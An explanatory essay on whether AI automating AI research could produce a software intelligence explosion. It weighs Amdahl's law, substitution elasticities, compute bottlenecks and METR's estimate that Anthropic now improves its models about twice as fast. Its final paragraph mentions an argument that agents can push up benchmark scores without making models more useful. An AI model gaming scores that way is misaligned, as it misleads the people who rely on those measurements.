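Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other ten days would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed ten. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. In general, if AI can speed up a share *a* of the work without limit, the whole project speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *a*).

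Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same mix of work however much faster part of it becomes. Researchers can often change the mix. If analysis takes almost no time but experiments are slow, they can plan and analyse each experiment more carefully and run fewer of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law covers the first two and assumes that the bottlenecks are as strong as they can be.

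### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure the strength of a bottleneck by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. If σ = 0, the company never changes the mix, like a bus company that needs one driver per bus whatever drivers cost.

The usual formula keeps σ constant whatever the mix. With compute C, labour L and a weight w between 0 and 1, output is

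[w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then levels off because the compute term is fixed. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ten times the labour gives 1.82 times the output, a hundred times the labour gives 1.98 times, and no amount of labour can more than double output. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, rising to 32 times the starting level at σ = 0.83 and 1,024 times at σ = 0.91. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling.

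Such a ceiling is a limit of tractability if the inputs are the tasks AI can do and the tasks it can't, but a limit of compute if the inputs are thinking and the computing power for experiments.

### Capability and efficiency

Many models of the research loop add up all research labour into a single number. Taken literally, they imply that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) avoids this by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks. The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

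If AI labour became unlimited, research capacity would approach

L × (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers, *a* is the automated share, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main estimate uses σ = 0.61, and with 90% of tasks automated the ceiling is then about 366 times the human-only level. A factor of 10 comes from moving all the people to the remaining tenth of the tasks. The other factor of about 37 arises because unlimited work on the automated tasks partly makes up for limited work on the rest.

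| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Ceiling with 50% automated | With 90% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |
| 0.83 | 59 | 763,000 | 580 billion |

These four elasticities span the range that Tadepalli considers, but nobody has measured the true value. The last row extrapolates the formula far beyond any data. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't help much in choosing between the rows, because every ceiling in the table is at least that high.

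A company gets close to its ceiling only with a great deal of AI labour. Here is what the formula gives for σ = 0.61 and 90% of tasks automated:

| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | Research capacity, as a multiple of the human-only level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 315 |
| 100,000 | 354 |

The tenfold test for premise 4 gives different results at the two ends of this table. Going from 100 to 1,000 triples research capacity, so inference compute is the main limit there. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 12%, because by then the company is waiting for the tasks that AI can't do.

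More capability doesn't help much either if AI labour is scarce. With AI labour at 100 times the human staff, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% lifts capacity only from 68 to 101, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Capacity can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour.

An increase in research capacity may also produce a smaller proportional increase in the speed of progress. In Tadepalli's model, technology A improves at a rate proportional to R^λ × A^(1−β), where R is research capacity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ were 0.5, a 366-fold rise in capacity would speed up progress only 19-fold.

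Because of β, more research doesn't automatically lead to a software intelligence explosion. Suppose a company doubles the total research it has ever done. Tadepalli's "efficiency returns" are the number of times efficiency doubles as a result, and the "capability returns" are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both have to be above 1 for an explosion. If the efficiency returns are too low, the company can't supply enough AI labour for the next round, and if the capability returns are too low, the tasks left to people hold back everything else.

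### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, which is barely enough to sustain an explosion.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more training compute. Based on data about how work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon appears to automate about 60% of the work still left to people. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45, so doubling total research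 raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli also drew them at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns alone fell short in 37%, capability returns alone in 7%, and both in 7%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

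The rate of efficiency progress is the largest single source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on a logarithmic scale. The lowest counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale, so it leaves out most of the improvement they measured.

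Taken at face value, the calibration suggests that a shortage of AI labour is more likely than tasks AI can't do to prevent an explosion. But the capability estimate is weaker than it looks in the simulations. The crucial figure of 60% comes from just 15 tasks that take people between four and 18.5 hours. The capability returns fall to about 1.4 if the fit includes tasks of one to four hours, and to about 0.5 if the elasticity between tasks is also zero.

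A more serious problem for the question of uneven tractability is that Tadepalli treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard, which implies that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do every task up to eight hours and none beyond. Real models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. METR's tasks are also clearly defined and automatically scored, while the parts of research that AI is most likely to struggle with are judgements that are hard to check. The horizon could therefore keep rising while AI makes little progress on some tasks.

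The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. It uses chips only to run AI researchers, so a company could meet both conditions and still stall because it couldn't run enough experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges this, along with an omission that might make an explosion more likely. The model would treat an AI that chose research directions far better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that one task.

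### If some tasks never yield

The model also assumes that no task stays out of reach forever. As technology improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero. This assumption rules out anything like the blocked row in the grid of technologies.

Suppose instead that AI never learns to do 5% of research tasks. Research capacity then can't exceed about 2,170 times the human-only level if σ = 0.61, 72 times if σ = 0.3, or 20 times under Amdahl's law. By Tadepalli's definition, a software intelligence explosion is impossible in this case, because further progress no longer raises the limit.

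Progress would slow gradually after research capacity reached the limit. With efficiency returns of 1.07 and no duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.9 times as long as the last. If the first took a day, the tenth would take about eleven months. After the tenth doubling, AI would be about a thousand times as efficient as when capacity stopped growing. Permanently unsolvable tasks therefore rule out endless acceleration, but they may still allow a very large jump in efficiency.

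The patch also might not stay at 5%. AI could make people faster at the remaining tasks, which the model doesn't allow, or researchers could find a way to do without them. Premise 3 is that researchers can't do without these tasks. If that premise holds, the size of the patch and the elasticity σ determine how much AI can speed up research before the slowdown begins.

### Apples out of reach

A patch can hold back progress even if every task in it is only temporarily beyond AI. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. If agents can reach a share *h* of them, the share nobody has found yet is

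*h* × e^(−pH − qG) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−pH),

where H and G are the amounts spent on human researchers and agents, and p and q are the rates at which each finds improvements.

In a hypothetical case, agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do, while $1 million spent on people alone would leave 37% of all the improvements unfound. The best plan is to spend about $260,000 on agents first, which leaves 44% unfound. People alone would have needed about $810,000 to get that far. After that, every dollar should go to people. Doubling the agents' budget instead would reduce the unfound share only to 40%, and no amount spent on agents alone could reduce it further.

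The agents in this example produce a one-time saving of about $550,000. They don't change how quickly people find what is left, so progress jumps and then returns to its old pace until more capable agents arrive. Other growth models, in which AI multiplies people's productivity or replaces them outright, predict a lasting acceleration.

Some evidence for this pattern appeared in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings. By comparison, Muon, an optimiser that people invented in 2024, cut the time of the nanoGPT speedrun by 21% on its own. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents could contribute between a week and a month of a professional's work to an algorithm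 before getting stuck. More capable AI systems have appeared since, which in the model means they can reach more of the tree.

Progress can become self-sustaining if the improvements that agents find help the next generation find harder ones. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current ability. Each generation's gain leads to a larger one if there are many, but if there are few, the gains shrink and agents have to wait for people to help them reach the harder improvements, even if there are many of those. A shortage of improvements at one level of difficulty could therefore stall automated research for a while, and an average success rate would not reveal it.

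Cunningham and Shetty set compute aside and assume that agents are plentiful, so only tractability limits progress in their analysis. They suspect that agents can make relatively few improvements to pre-training, because testing a change at scale takes so long, and many more to prompts and the software around a model.

### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem in the economy as a whole. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Tasks like choosing the matrix are weak links, because they limit output however well everything else works.

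Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of all costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

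With 95% of tasks automated in this way, output would be about 3.6 times as high. Tadepalli's ceiling for the same share and elasticity is 72 times. The two differ by a factor of exactly 20 because Jones and Tonetti keep the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged, while Tadepalli moves everybody to the remaining 5%. An AI company can probably move many of its researchers, but not all of them will be good at the remaining tasks.

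History suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's assessment of which tasks businesses automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency without capability isn't enough.

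Their forecasts depend on how fast automation spreads and whether it eventually reaches every task. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, growth in their main scenario rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth can become explosive, with incomes in the model reaching infinity around 2060. If some tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

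These forecasts concern an economy full of physical work, so they are weak evidence about AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. They do show that growth can be explosive despite weak links if automation keeps removing them, because this raises the ceiling. For σ = 0.3, the ceiling rises from 27 with 90% of tasks automated to 720 with 99% and about 19,300 with 99.9%.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Its model has two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all of software research and just 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within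 six years. Progress in other sectors and extra money for research contribute to this growth, so it is not a software intelligence explosion. The speed of automation is crucial in this model because it determines whether bottlenecks last for decades or are removed before they have much effect.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even an AI that could do every research task might run short of compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are good substitutes.

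In their main analysis, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. With that value and equal weights, increasing labour 100-fold while holding compute fixed would raise research output about 35-fold. A shortage of chips would then not prevent a software intelligence explosion, but one could still fail to happen if ideas became harder to find too quickly.

Their second analysis measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The compute needed for one such experiment has grown with the models, so its price has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. An explosion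 would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

The choice between 2.58 and zero depends on whether small experiments are good enough. The data can't settle this, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, which fixes the number of possible large experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to the final training runs of released models, which suggests that research used more compute than training, not less. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio varied, and nobody knows whether it did.

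Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that formulas like these exaggerate the bottleneck. Economists' estimates for other industries usually put the elasticity between labour and capital below 1. Applied to AI research with equal weights, these estimates imply that unlimited AI labour could make software progress 2 to about 100 times as fast. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a maximum speed-up of about 6 times.

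Some of Davidson's objections to using these estimates are much stronger than others. A good one is that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would increase AI labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that making every researcher at a company as good as its best would speed up progress about sixfold.

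If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But this doesn't increase the number of experiments at the scale of the largest runs, and some important gains appear only at large scale. Davidson replies that the number of these large experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. That is some evidence that they aren't essential, though the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and may have made up for the loss.

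Perhaps the strongest argument is that AI research can use several methods that need different amounts of compute. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, collect better data, or improve the software around a model. The formula describes one fixed way of working, but a company with abundant AI labour would switch to whichever method made the best use of that labour, so only a bottleneck that affected every method would stop it.

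Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't slow an explosion much at first but could well do so later. An explosion here means that software improvements multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, with no new hardware, and Davidson gives this a 10–40% chance despite compute bottlenecks. Davidson's best guess for the elasticity in the formula is between about 0.83 and 1, based on judgements about what abundant AI labour could do rather than on measurements.

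The value of extra thinking also depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) describes innovation as a search for high ground. If the height of each point is random, thinking can't predict where to look, so progress depends entirely on how many points people can test, which in AI research is limited by compute. If the landscape has a pattern, an AI that learns the pattern can skip most of the tests. Different parts of AI research may therefore have very different elasticities, which a single average for a whole company would hide.

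### How short can a cycle get?

Abundant AI labour must also be able to work in parallel. Most models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but the timing would depend on how quickly technology improves our ability to use so many researchers at once.

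Finally, each turn of the research loop takes time. Toby Ord calls this the generation time in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An AI has to finish an improvement before its successor can use it. Most growth models instead treat progress as continuous, so in these models improvements start to compound immediately.

If every improvement cycle takes at least a month, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. For capability to become infinite by some date (a singularity), cycle times must shrink toward zero fast enough that infinitely many cycles fit in a finite period. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity. If it takes 1/2ⁿ years, all the cycles together take one year, and even a fixed improvement in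 each cycle would produce a singularity.

Ord borrows an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI doubles computing speed in two years. The faster AI needs one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take just under four years, but every later one takes a month. Speed then grows at a steady exponential rate of about 4,000-fold a year instead of becoming infinite.

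An agent can rewrite its own prompts in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Training a new model can take months, and designing a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. Extra chips can shorten a training run only so far, so the minimum time per generation depends partly on compute and partly on tractability, measured by how long experiments take.

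Tadepalli's 49% comes from a continuous model in which any software intelligence explosion is also a singularity, with capability reaching infinity in finite time. With a floor on generation time, the same conditions could still produce very rapid growth, but not a singularity. Ord expects that growth would speed up as AI shortened the cycle, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would fit either the start of this path or the approach to a singularity, so we couldn't tell the two apart from a short period of data.

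## Do the AI companies' own figures show a limit?

A year of data may show whether anything is slowing the research loop now, but it can't show whether growth will settle or keep accelerating. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal records in the autumn of 2026, and they surprised many people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

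### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

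METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

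| Analysis | Growth of the index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

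METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration has therefore happened while people still do or direct the most important work.

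*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against a severe slowdown soon, but outsiders can't examine METR's reasons for the finding. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

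Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### One jump or a steeper line?

A single large improvement could double average growth over a year, but if progress then returned to its old pace, the improvement would matter much less for the research loop than a lasting change. The obvious candidate for such a jump is Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, which scored well above earlier models. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone would fit one jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that explanation, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

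A jump combined with faster growth is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. There are too few models to distinguish this from METR's steady growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. These estimates probably share some data with the November estimate, so the agreement is weaker confirmation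 than it looks.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

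Cotra's main argument is that researchers must have sped up far more than the models have. Effective compute, a measure of overall capability, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software. Suppose each of these used to grow threefold a year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. At twice the pace, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. Training compute still contributes only a factor of 3, so software has to contribute a factor of 27. That is three years of progress at the old rate, so software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software had been contributing twice as much as training compute (on a logarithmic scale), it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

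Cotra also assumes that the pace of software progress depends on the square root of labour times experiment compute. If experiment compute keeps growing at its usual rate, labour has to become 4 times as effective to double that pace and 9 times as effective to triple it.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace rises from month to month. Cotra guesses that it has now reached about 10 times the old level, though substantially more or less is plausible. This is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company, rather than a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

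Cotra's result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table assumes that software and training compute used to contribute equally and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of software progress | Increase in effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

If progress has doubled but AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, AI's share of the speed-up is 1.8, and the last column becomes 6.8. The argument also needs several assumptions:

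- Growth on the index corresponds to growth in effective compute.
- Training compute and experiment compute have kept growing at their old rates.
- Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.
- More effective labour caused the acceleration, and AI progress did not simply become easier for a while.

METR's finding on training compute supports part of the second assumption. The last assumption is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If so, labour has increased less than Cotra estimates.

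Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, saying internal models increase their output about 12-fold. Such reports are weak support. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though these developers had less experience with AI tools than Anthropic's staff.

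### What eight times as much code implies

The volume of code provides a separate estimate of how much faster researchers work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR asked what this implies for their total output if AI helps only with coding. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

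The answer hardly changes with other elasticities. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have no use for 8 times as much code. Even if coding were instant, they could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it, and they would then need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck within their jobs.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Code per hour, relative to before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output, relative to before AI |
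|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa considers the first row implausible, since it requires researchers to have almost stopped coding.

All of this assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask for programs they would not have written themselves. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, developers with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task as developers without it. Kwa adjusts for a value in the middle of that range and assumes that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, and finds that output increases by a factor of about 2. The central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

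To convert researchers' output into research progress, Kwa uses Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 when compute is fixed. Multiplying labour by 2.8 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. That is far below the factor of 9 in Cotra's calculation, mainly because Kwa doesn't first subtract the contribution of training compute. If software has to improve three times as fast, Greenblatt's exponent implies 7.4 times as much labour.

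### Compute or tractability?

In Kwa's calculation, 8 times the code leads to 2.8 times the output per researcher and 1.8 times the progress. Output grows less than code because AI doesn't speed up tasks other than coding in the model, which is a limit of tractability in the sense of the AI's skill. The further drop to 1.8 reflects the compute needed for research. Both limits are assumptions of the model, so the result can't confirm that either exists.

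The same is true of Cotra's result. Its gap between labour and overall progress comes from training compute, experiment compute and ideas that get harder to find, because the calculation includes no other obstacles. A model with no compute limit could produce the same threefold speed-up in software. If AI makes 74% of software research ten times as fast and doesn't help with the other 26%, the whole goes about three times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Staff who thought mainly of the tasks where AI helps might still report working ten times as fast.

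Outsiders can't tell whether a company's research is limited by a shortage of compute for experiments or by tasks that AI can't do. Ten times as many chips would relieve only the shortage. Both limits may well apply, since a researcher can spend the morning deciding what to test and the afternoon waiting for the results.

The figures narrow down how strong the compute bottleneck can be. The next table shows how much labour it would take to triple the pace of software progress, assuming equal weights and unchanged experiment compute.

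| Elasticity between labour and experiment compute | Labour needed for a threefold speed-up | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | 2 |
| 0.65 | 64 times | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 14 times | 16 |
| 1 | 9 times | no limit |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's main estimate) | 5.8 times | no limit |

If more labour has tripled the pace of software progress, the elasticity in this formula must be at least about 0.61. Davidson likewise concludes that the speed-up rules out the strong bottleneck views of some economists, who hold that faster growth in labour achieves little unless compute also grows faster. But if the true overall speed-up is only 1.4 times, the minimum elasticity falls to about 0.46.

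A bottleneck could appear later, and Davidson still considers that plausible. If the elasticity were 0.65, Anthropic would already be close to the largest possible speed-up, and its next improvements in AI labour would add very little. METR's forecast of another year without obvious bottlenecks is some evidence against an elasticity of 0.65, though the forecast's basis is secret. A roughly tenfold increase in labour would point to an elasticity near 1, but Cotra assumed an elasticity of 1 to get that figure.

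The figures also don't show what would happen without new chips. Anthropic's training compute was growing throughout the period, so some of the new software may have helped only because it came with larger training runs. Davidson also raises this possibility. METR's result is therefore better evidence that AI can speed up research now than that a software intelligence explosion is possible.

### What Google found

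Google came to a more modest conclusion about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with its newest large model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

If there were a bottleneck, parts of the work would get faster while the overall pace barely changed. A company would also see this pattern early on, when AI has sped up only a few small parts of the work. Kwa's estimates for Anthropic went through a similar stage. Code output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. As recently as April, Anthropic described its overall acceleration as well short of a doubling and said that it was concentrated in engineering execution. Google could be some months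 behind Anthropic, or it could be held back by a bottleneck, and one assessment isn't enough to tell which.

Gemini 4 Argon was a large advance over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of that class, released over seven months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points on a benchmark index that Artificial Analysis compiles independently of Google. That is 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's smaller line, had already achieved about half of the gain, with a score of 41.

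A big gain between two models doesn't contradict Google's finding, since it could come from larger training runs or from ideas that people had over several years. The gain also can't be compared with gains on AECI, which has a different scale. But Argon shows that a company could catch up with one of its strongest rivals without any significant end-to-end acceleration from AI, at least by its own assessment. That would be surprising if automation had already given the other companies a decisive advantage.

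### How much of the work does Claude lead?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

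An extrapolation like this assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the work that AI has already taken over. It also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but companies do more of whatever becomes easier. Suppose a company has 100 projects, and Claude leads all 26 of the easy ones. If the company triples the number of easy projects because they now take little effort, Claude leads 78 of 152, or 51%. Its share has almost doubled, even though it can't lead any kind of project that it couldn't lead before.

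Even so, a change in the mix of projects alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. A company that started with one easy project and 99 others would need about 35 easy ones to reach that share, if the number of others stayed the same. Claude has probably moved into kinds of work that it could not lead before, but a single percentage can't show whether it is approaching the hardest kinds of work.

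### Could the speed-up stop at two?

Ramez Naam's model, in which the difficulty of building an AI grows with the square of its ability, allows a sceptical reading of these figures. In the model, AI ability levels off if hardware is fixed. But if hardware grows fourfold in each generation, and research output equals the researchers' ability multiplied by the hardware, then human researchers of constant ability do four times as much research in each generation as in the last. That is enough to double the ability of the AI they build.

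Once AI does the research, its growing ability also contributes to the research. In the model, the gain per generation then settles at fourfold, or two doublings instead of one. Replacing people with AI therefore makes progress exactly twice as fast, and the pace then stays constant. On this reading, Anthropic's doubling could be the whole effect of automation.

Anthropic has not finished replacing people, which counts against this reading. If Claude led only about a quarter of the work in August, and that was enough for most of a doubling in the pace of progress, full automation should more than double it. In the same model, that happens if difficulty grows more slowly than the square of ability. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, progress would be three times as fast after the switch. This argument depends on METR's tentative attribution of the speedup to AI and on Anthropic's use of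 a model to rate Claude's share of the work, so it makes a twofold limit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Nathan Lambert argued in March that agents can push up test scores without making models more useful. If he is right, Anthropic's doubling may mean less than it seems to, because AECI is made up of such scores.

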